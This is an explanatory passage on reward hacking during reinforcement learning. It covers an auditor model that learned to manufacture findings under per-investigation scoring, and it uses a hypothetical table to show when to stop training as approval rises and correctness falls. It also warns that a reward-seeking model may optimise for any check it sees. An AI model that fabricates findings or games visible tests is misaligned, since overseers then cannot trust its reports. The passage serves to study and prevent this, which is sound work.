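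Changing how evaluators judge may help more. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. When they scored each investigation alone, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established. A reward based on comparing two investigations of the same model was harder to exploit. They also had to include models without hidden bad behaviour, because otherwise the auditor raised too many false alarms. The equivalent for a grant-writing model would be to include requests for which the best answer is that the idea is not worth pursuing.

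### Stopping when outcomes stop improving

These limits don't determine when to stop training. A developer can decide that by running a small version of the outcome audit at regular intervals as training proceeds. In this hypothetical run, the developer checks 400 answers each time.

| Training step | Predicted approval | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 58% |
| 200 | 1.0 | 65% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 69% |
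| 600 | 2.4 | 70% |
| 800 | 2.9 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 3.3 | 64% |

Predicted approval rises throughout training, but correctness levels off after step 400. A sensible rule, set before training, would be to stop after two checks in a row without a new high in correctness, then return to the version with the highest correctness. Here, training would end at step 1,000, and the developer would keep the policy from step 600.

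Waiting for a statistically significant fall would take too long. With 400 answers at each check, the difference between two checks has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, so even the fall from 70% to 64% is barely detectable. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,000 answers per check. Using the same requests at every check also reduces the margin, because differences in difficulty then largely cancel out.

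If the developer chooses the version with the best test score, that score will slightly overstate the version's quality. The developer should therefore measure the chosen policy again on requests that were not used to choose it. The tests should also stay hidden from the policy, because a reward-seeking model might optimise for any check it can see, just as it would for a grader.

Checking the outcomes of research plans is too slow and expensive to do repeatedly. A developer training a policy to write such plans would have to set a cautious limit in advance on how far it can move from the starting model, and check outcomes only once, in a small comparison between the trained policy's plans and the starting model's.
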